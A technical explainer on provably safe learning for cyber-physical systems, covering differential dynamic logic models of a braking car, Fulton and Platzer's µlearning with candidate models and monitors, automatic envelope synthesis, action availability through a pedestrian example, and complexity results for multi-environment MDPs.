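The differential equations in a model are an assumption about how the world behaves, and only observation can support them. The controller is deduced from the equations and the safety goal. Many model updates therefore change the equations first, in response to data or to what an engineer expects to go wrong, and then derive a new controller and proof.

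Changing the equations alone would break the proof. Suppose an engineer takes the dry-road model with b = 8 m/s² and changes only the physics, so that the brakes deliver 4 m/s². The invariant is still d ≥ v²/16, which a car at 20 m/s and 25 m exactly satisfies. After braking for half a second, the car is at 18 m/s and 15.5 m, but the invariant requires 20.25 m, so the induction step fails. Once the engineer also puts b = 4 into the controller's test and the invariant, the same three commands succeed.

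### The update library

Fulton and Platzer describe five general updates.

| Update | Differential equations | Controller | Proof script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantiate parameters | Numbers replace symbols | Same substitution | Same substitution |
| Replace worst-case bounds with approximations | No change | Tests use tighter bounds | Extra steps prove the bounds |
| Add a disturbance term | A rate gains an unknown term | Tests allow for the worst disturbance | Invariant allows for it too |
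| Make a static obstacle circle | The obstacle gets equations of its own | Tests use the distance to its whole path | Extra steps prove that it stays on the path |
| Learn linear dynamics | A search finds them in data | Derived from their solutions | Written from scratch |

**Instantiating parameters.** The proof for the car holds for every positive b, so it covers all three braking candidates from the previous section (b = 2, 4 and 8). *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) similarly notes that engineers can often generate monitors for a new machine without a new proof, as long as choosing parameter values is enough to model that machine faithfully. The automatic version of this update also works out which variables are parameters and which values the initial condition permits. In the car model, the program changes d, v, c and t but only reads A, b and T, so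 these three are the parameters, and init requires them to be positive.

**Replacing worst-case bounds** makes an existing candidate less restrictive. Suppose air resistance slows the car in proportion to its speed, so that v' = A − kv with k = 0.05 per second. A cautious controller ignores the resistance and assumes that half a second of acceleration takes the car from 20 to 21 m/s. The exact answer is 20.49 m/s, but it contains an exponential function, which the prover's decision procedure for real arithmetic cannot handle. The first terms of the exponential's series give an upper bound of 20.51 m/s using only multiplication and addition. At b = 8 m/s², the car then has to allow 26.3 m for braking instead of 27.6 m. The new script must prove that the bound never falls below the true speed.

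### Adding a disturbance to the braking car

The disturbance update produces the kind of model mentioned earlier, in which an unknown but bounded term w adds to the car's acceleration. The value of w may change from one control round to the next but stays constant within a round. Fulton and Platzer give w separate lower and upper bounds. With the same bound W in both directions, the car model becomes:

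```
init  ≡ A > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ 0 ≤ W < b ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2(b − W))
ctrl  ≡ c := 0  ∪
        (?(d ≥ vT + (A + W)T²/2 + (v + (A + W)T)²/(2(b − W))); c := 1)
plant ≡ w := *; ?(−W ≤ w ≤ W); t := 0;
        {d' = −v, v' = cA − (1 − c)b + w, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
safe  ≡ d ≥ 0
```

The controller has to assume the worst disturbance both when the car speeds up, where w may push it forward and A becomes A + W, and when it brakes, where w may work against the brakes and b becomes b − W. With b = 4, A = 2 and W = 0.5 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 23.4 m of clear road ahead before it may speed up, compared with 20.4 m without the disturbance.

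In the script, only the invariant changes, to d ≥ v²/(2(b − W)). The spare distance is again the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the invariant requires. If the brakes actually deliver r = b − w, then after s seconds of braking the spare distance has changed by

(r/(b − W) − 1) · s · (v − rs/2)

The first factor is not negative because r is at least b − W, and the last is not negative because the car never rolls backwards, so v ≥ rs. Without a disturbance, braking left the spare distance unchanged. With one, braking can also increase the spare distance, since the car usually brakes harder than the controller assumed. For acceleration, the worst case is w = W for the full T seconds, which the controller's test covers.

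The model monitor changes as well. Fulton and Platzer's monitor includes the disturbance as a variable, but a car has no sensor for it. For this model, the monitor can calculate the disturbance from the change in speed. After a braking round, it checks that the measured deceleration, (v − v⁺)/t⁺, lies between b − W and b + W, and that the car has covered (v + v⁺)t⁺/2. Slowing from 10 to 8.2 m/s in half a second is a deceleration of 3.6 m/s², which passes if the car has covered 4.55 m.

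A disturbance that changes within a round would fail this check. If the brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² for a quarter of a second and 3.5 m/s² for the next quarter, the car covers about 3 cm less than the monitor predicts.

The candidates in the cruise control experiment came from two of these updates. Fulton and Platzer first inserted the unknown factor p into the equation for relative speed and derived a verified controller. They then used parameter instantiation to set p to particular values.

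### An obstacle that starts to move

Candidates can also represent doubt about what an object is. A robot's camera may detect something ahead without showing whether it will stay put, move in a straight line or swing back and forth. One update in the library starts from a model with a fixed obstacle at (x, y) and adds the equations

x' = −y, y' = x

With these equations the obstacle circles the origin at one radian per second. (The paper has y' = −x, which would make the obstacle follow a hyperbola.) The new controller keeps the robot away from the whole circle, wherever the obstacle currently is. For example, if the obstacle is at (3, 0) and the robot at (−5, 0), they are 8 m apart, but the circle passes within 2 m of the robot. The obstacle would reach that point in about three seconds, so the controller has to treat the distance as 2 m.

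The new proof relies on the obstacle staying on its circle. The update inserts steps called differential cuts, each of which proves a fact about the motion that the rest of the proof can use. Here the fact is that x² + y² is constant, because its rate of change is 2x·(−y) + 2y·x = 0.

### Learning the equations from data

The four updates so far need a verified model to start from. The fifth, Learn Linear Dynamics, needs only recordings of how the system behaved and a safety condition. It returns differential equations, a controller, an initial condition and a proof script, in these steps:

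1. Search exhaustively through the possible differential equations for ones that agree with the recordings.
2. Solve these equations and use the solutions to work out when each action is safe.
3. Prove the result by splitting the control program into its branches and solving the equations on each branch.

The method covers only linear differential equations whose solutions belong to a part of real arithmetic that a computer can decide. Constant acceleration qualifies because its solutions are polynomials in time. The full algorithm is in chapter 9 of Fulton's doctoral thesis, *Verifiably Safe Autonomy for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018).

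The computation needed for an exhaustive search grows quickly with the number of state variables. A linear system with two state variables has six coefficients if each equation includes a constant. Trying ten values for each coefficient means testing a million systems. With four state variables, there are 20 coefficients and 10²⁰ systems.

The recordings may also fit more than one equation. Suppose the only recording is of a car that slows from 10 to 8 m/s in half a second. A constant deceleration of 4 m/s² fits this, and so does a deceleration proportional to speed, as with some magnetic brakes. Over that half second, the distances given by the two equations differ by only 2 cm. But the predicted stopping distance from 10 m/s is 12.5 m for constant deceleration and 22.4 m for proportional deceleration. If the search considers only equations with polynomial solutions, it will never find the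 proportional one. Its controller would have a valid proof but still be dangerous on a car with magnetic brakes.

Braking for another half-second would separate the two explanations, because the predicted speeds would then be 6 and 6.4 m/s. If several explanations fit the recordings, the designer can put them all on the list and let the agent rule out wrong ones while driving.

### Deriving the envelope automatically

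Each update in the library includes its own rule for changing the controller. Later work derives the controller's tests directly from the equations. In *CESAR* (Control Envelope Synthesis via Angelic Refinements), Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) ask the engineer for a sketch that contains the possible actions, the differential equations and the safety condition. The algorithm fills in the missing invariant and the missing test before each action. Kabra and colleagues argue that engineers are good at describing a system and listing its actions, and that finding the exact conditions for safety is much harder.

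Their main example is a train that must not pass the end of its permitted track, with the same two actions as the car. The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. A state belongs to the best possible invariant if a perfect controller could keep the train safe from there forever:

```
[((a := A ∩ a := −b); plant)*] safe
```

The symbol ∩ marks a choice that the controller makes in its own interest. The environment decides how many rounds there are and how long each lasts, up to T seconds.

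This formula contains a loop that the algorithm cannot work out directly, so it makes the game harder for the controller by requiring it to pick one action and keep to it forever. If the train only brakes, repeated rounds of braking are the same as one continuous stop, and the loop disappears. Solving the braking equations then gives the stopping condition, d > v²/(2b). For the acceleration test, the algorithm finds the states from which one round of acceleration leaves the stopping condition true. The result is the formula derived by hand for the car, with > in place of ≥.

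Committing to one action is not always enough. In another example, a robot in the horizontal part of an L-shaped corridor can only go left or down at a fixed speed V. It crashes if it goes left forever or turns down before the corner, so it has to go left and then turn down at the corner. If the algorithm allows one change of action, it finds that the horizontal part is safe as long as the robot travels less than the corridor's width in T seconds. For a corridor 2 m wide and T = 0.5 s, the robot has to be slower than 4 m/s.

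The algorithm can sometimes prove that its answer is the best one by showing that the environment can force a crash from every state outside the invariant. Every solution must allow at least one action in each state of the invariant. This requirement applies to each envelope separately, so several candidates may have no allowed action in common.

CESAR depends on quantifier elimination, whose worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Simplifying formulas along the way let one benchmark finish in 26 seconds; without this simplification, it exceeded the 20-minute time limit. Kabra and colleagues say that running time still limits how complex a problem CESAR can handle. When the equations have no usable solution, CESAR often finds a safe approximation.

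*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models in which the environment also makes choices, such as whether another car speeds up or brakes. For each point in the game where the controller has to decide, the method computes a condition that describes states from which the controller can still win. In a restricted form of the method, checking an action against these conditions takes polynomial time, so a monitor can do it while the machine runs. The method also handles goals such as reaching a destination.

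A designer can represent doubt about another car's behavior in two ways. The first is to list two candidates, a car that always speeds up and a car that always brakes. The agent can rule one out by watching, and then has more freedom. The second is to use a single candidate in which the car may do either at any moment. This candidate restricts the agent for the whole drive, but it stays accurate if the driver changes their mind, which would make both fixed candidates wrong.

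Some recent work uses language models. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025) applies *autoformalization*, the translation of informal descriptions into formal logic, to descriptions of motion. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) covers the next step, finding the proofs and controllers.

KeYmaera X can reject a wrong proof whether a person or a program wrote it, but it cannot check whether a formula describes the real car. If a language model writes d' = v instead of d' = −v, driving forward increases the distance to the obstacle in the model, so the safety proof becomes trivial and every action is permitted. This mistake does no harm if the µlearning list also contains an accurate model, and the faulty candidate's predictions fail as soon as the car moves. A mistake in the safety condition is worse. If the only accurate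 candidate uses d ≥ −5 as its safety condition, its equations match every observation and its proof is correct, but the car can still hit the obstacle. A person therefore has to read the safety condition of every candidate.

### How long the list gets

Fulton and Platzer say that an agent can apply updates while it is running, and that this sometimes makes sense, but they recommend applying them at design time because computing a new model and proof takes time. A car that travels at 20 m/s and makes two decisions a second would cover 520 m and make 52 decisions during a 26-second calculation. Parameter instantiation is the exception because it takes little computation to put numbers into a formula that already has a proof.

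A list made in advance has to cover every combination of unknowns. If the braking rate, the acceleration and the speed of an approaching obstacle can each take ten values, there are 1,000 candidates. With two actions, the agent then evaluates up to 2,000 controller monitors and 1,000 model monitors at every step, which a modern computer can do in far less than half a second. Each further unknown with ten values multiplies the number of candidates by ten, so ten unknowns would give ten billion, which is too many.

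The number of proofs grows more slowly than the number of candidates. All 1,000 candidates in this example can share one proof if they differ only in their parameters. A new proof is necessary when the equations change. If a designer is unsure whether there is a disturbance, whether air resistance matters and whether the obstacle moves, the eight combinations require up to eight proofs.

Ten values also leave gaps. If the list contains whole-number braking rates from 1 to 10 m/s² and the brakes deliver 4.3, every candidate fails the first time the car brakes. The designer can close the gaps by combining two updates. With a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s² either way, the candidate for 4 covers 3.5 to 4.5, and all ten together cover 0.5 to 10.5. The car then has to plan for the lowest rate in the candidate's range, which requires the extra 3 m calculated above. A finer grid reduces this extra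 distance, but halving the spacing for all three unknowns increases the list from 1,000 candidates to about 8,000. Feng and colleagues avoid this growth by replacing the list with numerical bounds.

### Who decides that the list is long enough

In the procedure that Fulton and Platzer suggest, the designer writes a set of updates, each describing a way in which the system's behaviour might change. A program then applies every update to every available model, repeatedly, up to a fixed number of rounds. Starting from one model, five updates applied over three rounds produce up to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 new models, although some will be duplicates.

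Updating the models weakens the assumption behind the safety theorem. The designer no longer has to write down the accurate model, provided that some sequence of updates leads to it from a model on the original list. But no proof can establish that such a sequence exists, because that depends on the real environment. Fulton and Platzer give no rule for choosing the number of rounds of updates and no way to measure how much of reality a list covers.

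Evidence that the list includes an accurate model has to come from engineering knowledge and from recordings. A designer can run the model monitors over recorded drives. A candidate passes a drive only if its monitor accepts every step, because the theorem needs one model that stays accurate throughout. If every candidate fails on the same drive, the list is too short. Finding a passing candidate for each drive supports the list only for conditions like the recorded ones. Even ten thousand recorded stops on dry and wet roads would not show whether any candidate is accurate on ice.

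People also need to be able to read the candidate models to judge the list. Fulton and Platzer prefer differential equations to large state machines partly because engineers have to understand a learned model to know what its safety proof covers. For example, an engineer who reads v' = −4 can see that the model assumes constant braking and ask whether the car will ever drive on ice, where braking may be weaker.

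If the car might drive on ice, the designer can add an ice candidate with b = 1 m/s² to the snow, wet-road and dry-road ones. At 10 m/s, this raises the distance the car needs before it may speed up from 35.5 m to 65.8 m. The larger distance applies until the car first brakes, even in summer.

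## Is there always an action that every candidate allows?

The µlearning safety theorem assumes that in every state at least one action passes the controller monitors of all surviving models. Fulton and Platzer call this condition action availability. They do not prove that a given list of candidates meets it, and some lists do not meet it.

Their published program has no branch for a state without a common action. The learner then has nothing to choose from, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. (Running out of candidate models is a different failure, because then no monitor is left to reject anything.)

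### Why a proof does not guarantee an action

Even for a single model, a safety proof does not show that some action is always allowed, because the proof covers only runs that pass every test. In Platzer's overview of dL, the axiom for tests is [?Q]P ↔ (Q → P), so [?Q]P is true whenever Q is false. If a designer replaced the car's whole controller with the test ?false, no round of the loop could finish, so the safety proof would be trivial and the controller monitor would reject every action.

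A designer can ensure that each model's envelope is never empty, for example by including an action without a test, such as the brake in the car model. But two such envelopes may still have no action in common. The snow, wet-road and dry-road candidates avoid this because all three allow the car to brake at any time. Candidates can conflict when they require different emergency manoeuvres.

### A pedestrian who may step either way

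A car is driving at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian who is standing in the middle of its lane. With brakes that deliver 2 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop. It can also swerve around the pedestrian if it starts at least 12 m away. The designer has two candidate models:

- In the step-left model, the pedestrian will step to the left at some point, so the car can pass safely on the right.
- In the step-right model, the pedestrian will step to the right, so the car can pass safely on the left.

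Neither model specifies when the pedestrian will step, so the pedestrian may still be in the middle of the lane when the car arrives. The car therefore cannot drive straight through.

Every half second the car chooses to drive on, stop, swerve left or swerve right. Once it begins stopping or swerving, it completes the manoeuvre. Driving on brings the car 5 m closer to the pedestrian and a swerve needs at least 12 m, so each model allows driving on from 17 m or more. The table lists what the models allow while the pedestrian stands still.

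| Distance | Step-left model | Step-right model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | drive on, stop, swerve right | drive on, stop, swerve left | drive on, stop |
| 25 m | drive on, stop, swerve right | drive on, stop, swerve left | drive on, stop |
| 20 m | drive on, swerve right | drive on, swerve left | drive on |
| 15 m | swerve right | swerve left | none |

At 25 m from the pedestrian, the car has its last chance to stop. Both models also allow it to drive on, because under each a swerve will still be possible later. A learner that prefers not to stop will drive on, and one second later the car is 15 m away.

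If the pedestrian steps left before the car reaches 15 m, the model monitor of the step-right model fails. The agent drops that model, and the car passes on the right without having to stop. If the pedestrian is still in the middle of the lane at that point, both models remain and allow opposite swerves. A later step would not help, because at the next decision the car will be 10 m away and can no longer swerve. Braking from 15 m would only reduce the collision speed to about 6.3 m/s.

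This outcome does not contradict the safety theorem, because the theorem applies only when the action availability condition holds. That is the only condition that has failed. The accurate model is still in the surviving set, the car is in a safe state, and the step-left and step-right invariants are both true. Each model still allows an action that is guaranteed to be safe under that model.

The conflict exists because the designer verified the swerve. If both proofs had covered only driving on and stopping, each model would have required 30 m to drive on, and the car could always have stopped. Making each candidate more permissive can therefore leave the agent with fewer options later.

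Fulton and Platzer's pedestrian simulation seems to avoid the problem. In one of its models the pedestrian walks along the sidewalk indefinitely, and in the other the pedestrian enters the crosswalk somewhere between its edges. A car that can stop before the crosswalk is safe in both cases. Fulton and Platzer divide the drive into subtasks, an intersection followed by the crosswalk, and restore the full list of models when a new subtask begins. They require every state in which a subtask can end to be a safe starting state for the next subtask's models. But in the example above, a car that began a pedestrian subtask at 15 m would be in a safe starting state for both models and still have no action that both allow.

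### Switching, hidden and known models

Safety with several models can mean three different things, depending on what the environment may do and what the controller knows:

- With a **switching model**, the environment may follow a different candidate in every round.
- With a **hidden model**, the environment follows one candidate throughout, and the controller does not know which. It can use what it has observed so far.
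- With a **known model**, the controller knows which candidate is true and can have a separate rule for each.

In dL, the difference between a switching and a hidden model is the position of the environment's choice. If the choice is inside the loop, the environment makes it again in every round:

```
[{ctrl; (plantL ∪ plantR)}*] safe
```

If it is outside the loop, the environment chooses once:

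```
[{ctrl; plantL}* ∪ {ctrl; plantR}*] safe
```

By Platzer's axiom for choices, the second formula is equivalent to two claims, [{ctrl; plantL}\*] safe and [{ctrl; plantR}\*] safe. Both claims must use the same program ctrl, although it may store past observations in its own variables. When the model is known, each claim can have its own controller, ctrlL or ctrlR. In all three cases, the designer also has to check that the controller always has an action it can take.

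The three problems have different answers for the pedestrian. The table gives the shortest distance from which a car at 10 m/s can be certain to avoid a collision. The last column assumes that in both models the pedestrian is also guaranteed to step by the time the car is 17 m away, so that the car knows the direction at a decision point while it is still at least 12 m away.

| Problem | Pedestrian may wait | Pedestrian steps by 17 m |
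|---|---|---|
| Switching model | 25 m | 25 m |
| Hidden model | 25 m | 12 m |
| Known model | 12 m | 12 m |

If the model can switch, swerving is never safe, because a pedestrian who has stepped left may step right while the car is passing, so the car must always be able to stop. If the model is hidden but fixed, the pedestrian's step shows which way the car can safely swerve, but only if it comes in time.

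A controller that works when the model can switch also works when the model is hidden but fixed, since an environment that never switches is a special case. A controller that works when the model is hidden also works when it is known. The table shows that neither statement holds in reverse.

µlearning starts from solutions to the known-model problem, in the form of one verified envelope per candidate, and uses them in an environment whose model is hidden. It combines the envelopes while the car is driving, without having checked in advance that they fit together.

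A single worst-case model is another way to solve the switching-model problem. In the pedestrian example, it makes the car stop at 25 m at the latest, even if the pedestrian has already stepped aside. µlearning is more permissive because the car no longer has to allow for a model once the agent has dropped it. Before that, the car may also drive on, relying on the pedestrian moving in time, and this is how it can reach a dead end. The worst-case model has no dead ends if its envelope contains an action in every state that the car can reach, and it remains accurate if the pedestrian turns back.

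If each candidate's envelope contains every action after which the car could still stay safe under that model, µlearning permits everything that a correct controller for the hidden-model problem would do. Such a controller's next action has to keep the car safe under every model that fits the observations, so the action belongs to all of their envelopes. The car in the example could therefore have avoided the dead end by stopping at 25 m, which µlearning would have allowed but not required. If the envelopes are smaller than this, µlearning may also reject safe actions that a well-designed worst-case model would accept.

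### When other road users are opponents

The pedestrian in the example chooses when to step, and other road users may choose when to brake, turn or speed up. A safe controller has to cope with the worst of these choices. Differential game logic, Platzer's extension of dL, describes such situations as games. It marks each choice as belonging either to the controller or to its opponent, as in the formula that CESAR uses for the train. The formula [α]φ then means that the controller has a winning strategy, which makes φ true whatever the opponent chooses. A controller that picks an option whose test fails loses, so a controller with no allowed action cannot have a winning strategy. This removes the loophole that ?false creates in dL.

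Each candidate is then a separate game with its own proved winning strategy. In the step-left game, the car can drive on while it is at least 17 m away and then swerve right. In the step-right game, it can do the same but swerve left. These two strategies do not guarantee that the car can win without knowing which game it is playing. For that, it needs a single strategy that makes the same choices in both games until the pedestrian's behaviour distinguishes them.

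Combining both games in one formula, [gameL ∪ gameR] safe, does not express this requirement. Differential game logic assumes that both players see every move, so the controller would see which game the opponent had chosen and could use a different strategy for each. The formula therefore describes the known-model problem.

One way to express the hidden-model problem is as a game whose state includes a list of the models not yet ruled out. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) construct such a game for systems with finitely many states in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*. In each round, the controller picks an action and the opponent picks any model on the list to produce the next state. The list then shrinks to the models that could have produced that state.

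The opponent's apparent ability to switch models in this game does not help it cause a crash. If the game reaches a crash, the model that the opponent used in the last round was still on the list, so it also allows every earlier step. That model could therefore have produced the whole sequence on its own.

### The problem with finitely many states

Computer scientists have studied the hidden-model problem in detail for Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a finite list of states and actions, and gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A multiple-environment MDP has several candidate environments, each with its own set of these probabilities. The agent sees the state but not which environment it is in, and the environment stays the same throughout.

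Raskin and Sankur (2014) introduced this model in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*. One of their examples is a medical treatment that has to work for two groups of patients when doctors cannot tell in advance which group a patient belongs to. They contrast the model with earlier methods that treat the uncertainty in each round as independent, as in the switching-model problem. Those methods don't use what the agent learns from its observations, so their guarantees tend to be too pessimistic.

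Their results concern probabilities but also apply to µlearning's stricter standard of safety. This is because, in these models, a strategy that stays safe with probability one in every environment exists exactly when there is a strategy under which every possible run is safe.

One step in Raskin and Sankur's algorithm for reaching a target is the check that µlearning lacks. The algorithm first finds the states from which the agent could succeed in both environments if it knew which one it was in. It then removes every state from which the agent cannot be sure of staying within this set. Applied to the pedestrian example, with one state for every 5 m, the first step keeps all distances from 15 m upwards, and the second step works backwards:

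1. At 15 m, with the pedestrian still in the middle, driving on is too late and either swerve may cause a collision. The algorithm removes this state.
2. At 20 m, driving on may lead to the state just removed, and swerving is still dangerous. The algorithm removes this state too.
3. At 25 m, the car can stop, so the algorithm keeps this state.

The car may then drive on from 30 m but not from 25 m. If both models guaranteed that the pedestrian would take a step by the time the car was 17 m away, the car could never be 15 m from a pedestrian who had not moved. The algorithm would then keep the 20 m state, and the car could also drive on from 25 m.

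With more than two environments, the agent's options depend on which environments its observations have ruled out. Van der Vegt and colleagues therefore examine pairs of a state and a set of remaining environments. This set can only shrink, which Suilen (2024) calls monotonic information gain in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*. Ruling out environments never makes a working strategy fail, because a strategy that works from some state with ten possible environments also works from that state with any subset of the ten.

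Suilen's overview of the field gives the difficulty of deciding whether an agent can stay safe with certainty:

| What the agent faces | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One known environment | Polynomial time |
| A fixed number of possible environments | Polynomial time |
| Any number of possible environments | PSPACE-complete |
| A state that it can only partly observe | EXPTIME-complete |

A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any such problem. The last row refers to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), where the agent may stay uncertain about the state throughout. Deciding safety in a POMDP can take exponential time.

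Van der Vegt and colleagues proved that the corresponding problem of reaching a target with probability one is also PSPACE-complete. They also constructed examples with 2n environments in which every successful strategy needs at least 2ⁿ memory states, because it has to remember which environments it has ruled out. With 20 environments, it needs at least 1,024. µlearning can store the same information in 20 bits, one for each candidate. Working out in advance what to do for every combination of remaining candidates is much harder than remembering the current one. In van der Vegt and colleagues' experiments, their program was faster than a method for general POMDPs in almost all cases.

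Later papers examine what an agent can achieve if it accepts a small risk. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two card games. In the first, one card is missing from a deck and the player has to name it. The player can repeatedly draw a card, look at it and put it back, and each new card rules out one possibility. In the second, the deck contains one duplicate, which the player has to name. No single draw rules anything out, but after many draws the most frequent card is very likely to be the duplicate. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that deciding whether an agent can bring its probability of success as close to one as it likes is PSPACE-complete. For a fixed number of environments, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

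µlearning could solve the first game but not the second. Every draw is possible under every model of the duplicate card, so no model monitor would ever fail. Each guess loses in all models but one, so the surviving models would never allow the agent to guess, and it would go on drawing cards forever. In this case the agent always has an allowed action but cannot complete its task.

Giving each candidate a probability does not resolve conflicts for an agent that has to be certain of success. Bordais and Raskin (2026) show in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* that, if every environment has a probability above zero, a strategy succeeds with probability one overall exactly when it succeeds with probability one in each environment. So even if the designer thinks there is a 90% chance that the pedestrian will step left, the car at 15 m has no action that is certain to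 be safe.

If an agent accepts some risk, the candidates' probabilities do matter. Suppose the chance of snow is 1% and a strategy is safe with an overall probability of 99.99%. In the worst case, all the failures happen on snow, and the strategy is only 99% safe there. Bordais and Raskin's algorithm computes the highest achievable probability of staying safe to any desired precision. It needs less memory than earlier methods, but still an exponential amount in general.

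An agent that accepts risk may also benefit from choosing at random. Raskin and Sankur give an example with two environments and two actions, which reach the target in one environment each. An agent that always takes the same action never reaches the target in one of the environments, but one that picks between the actions with equal probability reaches it half the time in both. Similarly, a random swerve would give the car at 15 m an even chance of avoiding the pedestrian under either model, but the µlearning theorem does not cover that choice.

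Two recent papers combine several environments with partial observation. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) looks for the strategy with the best reward in its worst environment. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses an equivalent form in which only the starting state is uncertain. These models fit a car whose sensors cannot locate the pedestrian exactly, while µlearning assumes the agent observes the whole state.

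These complexity results don't apply directly to hybrid systems, whose distances and speeds can take infinitely many values. A designer could divide distance and speed into small intervals and analyse the resulting finite model, but would have to prove that the finite model covers everything the real car can do.

### Making sure that an action remains

The simplest remedy is to give all candidates a common fallback action and prove that it always remains available. For this, the designer needs a condition J, the same for every candidate, with three properties:

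1. J is true at the start.
2. Whenever J is true, every candidate allows the fallback action.
3. Under every candidate, each action that its envelope allows keeps J true.

By induction, a common action is then always available. If J is true now, the agent can choose the fallback or any other common action. The accurate model is still in the surviving set and correctly describes what happens next, so by the third property J is also true in the next state.

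When the candidates differ in braking rate, the fallback is braking, and J can be always true because no candidate ever forbids braking. In the pedestrian example, the fallback is stopping, and J could be the condition that the car can still stop before reaching the pedestrian or has already begun to stop or swerve. Each candidate would then allow driving on only when the car is at least 30 m away. This removes the dead end, but the restriction remains after the agent has identified the right model. Even if the pedestrian steps left when the car is 40 m away, the car has to start swerving by 25 m instead of 12 m.

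A joint envelope avoids this drawback because it depends on which models have not yet been ruled out. While both pedestrian models remain, the car may drive on only from 30 m. Once the pedestrian has stepped left, only the step-left model remains, and its ordinary envelope lets the car drive on from 17 m. To verify a joint envelope, the designer needs a condition J for each set of remaining models. The proof has to show that whenever J is true, there is an action that every model in the set allows, and that every permitted action leads to a state where the J for the models remaining after that action is true.

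Two candidates give three possible non-empty sets of survivors, ten give 1,023, and a thousand give a number with 302 digits. Verifying every set is possible only for short lists or for lists whose structure simplifies the check, such as braking rates, where the strictest survivor alone determines what the car may do. Checking only pairs of models is not enough. For example, if there are three actions and each of three models forbids a different one, any two models both allow one action, but no action is allowed by all three.

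A designer can also add the switching model to the list of candidates. Its envelope makes the car stop in time, so the dead end disappears. But no step by the pedestrian can contradict this model, so it restricts the car for the whole drive, and the agent gains nothing from watching which way the pedestrian steps.

Approaching more slowly can also prevent the conflict. Suppose a swerve takes 1.2 seconds at any speed, which gives the 12 m needed at 10 m/s. At 5 m/s, the car needs 6 m to swerve and 6.25 m to stop. At 4.8 m/s or less, stopping takes no more room than swerving, so the car can wait for the pedestrian to move until its last chance to swerve and still have room to stop.

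## How does the agent rule out wrong models, and does it ever finish?

On a dry road, a car at 10 m/s needs 12.8 m of clear road before it can safely speed up, but the agent requires 35.5 m until it rules out the snow model. How soon the agent rules out the wrong models, if it ever does, affects its performance but not its safety.

### What each action reveals about the brakes

Suppose the car has a third action, coasting, in which it keeps its speed. Under the three braking candidates, half a second of each action from 10 m/s leads to these speeds:

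| Action | b = 2 | b = 4 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 11 m/s | 11 m/s | 11 m/s |
| Coast | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Brake | 9 m/s | 8 m/s | 6 m/s |

The agent can distinguish the candidates only by braking, because coasting and speeding up give no information about b, however long they last. The model monitors also contain the test for speeding up, which depends on b, but this part of the monitor never fails because the agent speeds up only when the test is true for every remaining candidate.

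A car that approaches a fixed obstacle will eventually brake, because at some distance braking is the only action the snow model allows. If the road is dry, braking rules out the snow model. But a car following another at 20 m/s may never have to brake, even if the designer assumes that the leading car may stop dead at any moment. Under that assumption, coasting for half a second is safe if the gap is at least vT + v²/(2b), which is 110 m on snow (b = 2) and 35 m on a dry road (b = 8). If both cars hold their speed, the follower can coast 110 m behind for the whole drive without finding out that the road is dry. Half a second of braking would reveal this, and the car would need about two seconds to regain its speed.

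During training, a learner that tries random actions will eventually brake. After training, it may take only the actions with the highest estimated reward, and braking on an open road is unlikely to be one of them. In the basic algorithm, the learner's table covers distance and speed but not the surviving set, so it cannot record that braking has a higher value while the snow model is still in that set. A designer could add the surviving set to the state. Three candidates give seven non-empty sets, so the table would be up to seven times as large.

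### Exploring, exploiting and eliminating

In the active version of µlearning, the agent looks for informative actions instead of waiting for them. Fulton and Platzer say that an action distinguishes a wrong candidate m from the accurate model m\* if taking it removes m from the surviving set. This can be checked only after the agent acts. To find such actions in advance, the agent needs a prediction method for each candidate, which takes the current state, an action and a duration, and returns the predicted next state.

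If each model predicts a single next state and the remaining models' predictions for an action differ, taking that action will rule out at least one model, whichever model is true, because the real result can't match every prediction. Braking is a distinguishing action because the three models predict 9, 8 and 6 m/s, but coasting is not because they all predict 10 m/s.

A learner normally has to balance exploring against exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best so far. Fulton and Platzer add a third option, eliminating, which means taking an action in order to remove a model. A number between 0 and 1, the elimination rate er, determines how often the agent insists on it. In the notation of the earlier listing, a selection step that fits their description reads:

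```
allowed := all actions a for which cm(s, a) is true in every survivor
experiments := all a in allowed for which the survivors' predictions differ
with probability er, if experiments is not empty:
    a := any action from experiments
otherwise:
    a := learner's choice from allowed
```

With er = 0.2, the agent must choose an experiment in one step out of five, if one is available. Once only one model remains, there is nothing left to compare, so the learner chooses freely.

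The agent picks its experiments from the same list of allowed actions as before, so every experiment is safe under every surviving model. The safety theorem therefore applies unchanged to the active version, whatever the value of er. The most direct test of a car's brakes would be to drive towards a wall and brake at the last moment. The agent cannot run this test while the snow model survives, because getting that close to the wall is unsafe under that model.

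An experiment can still lead into a dead end, so the active version has to assume action availability, just as the basic one does.

### The convergence theorems

Fulton and Platzer define two degrees of active experimentation. Both concern steps where some action is safe under all remaining models and would rule out at least one of them. A process has locally active experimentation if it always rules out at least one model at such a step, and it is er-active if it does so with probability er. Their results concern processes with an accurate model and a finite action space, meaning that the controller has finitely many possible outcomes in any state.

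- **Theorem 2.** The accurate model m\* is in the surviving set at every step.
- **Theorem 3.** Let the process be er-active and let m be a wrong candidate. If every state has an action that is safe under all models and distinguishes m from m\*, the probability that the agent has dropped m by step i tends to 1 as i grows.
- **Corollary.** If this condition holds for every wrong candidate, the surviving set shrinks to {m\*} with probability one.

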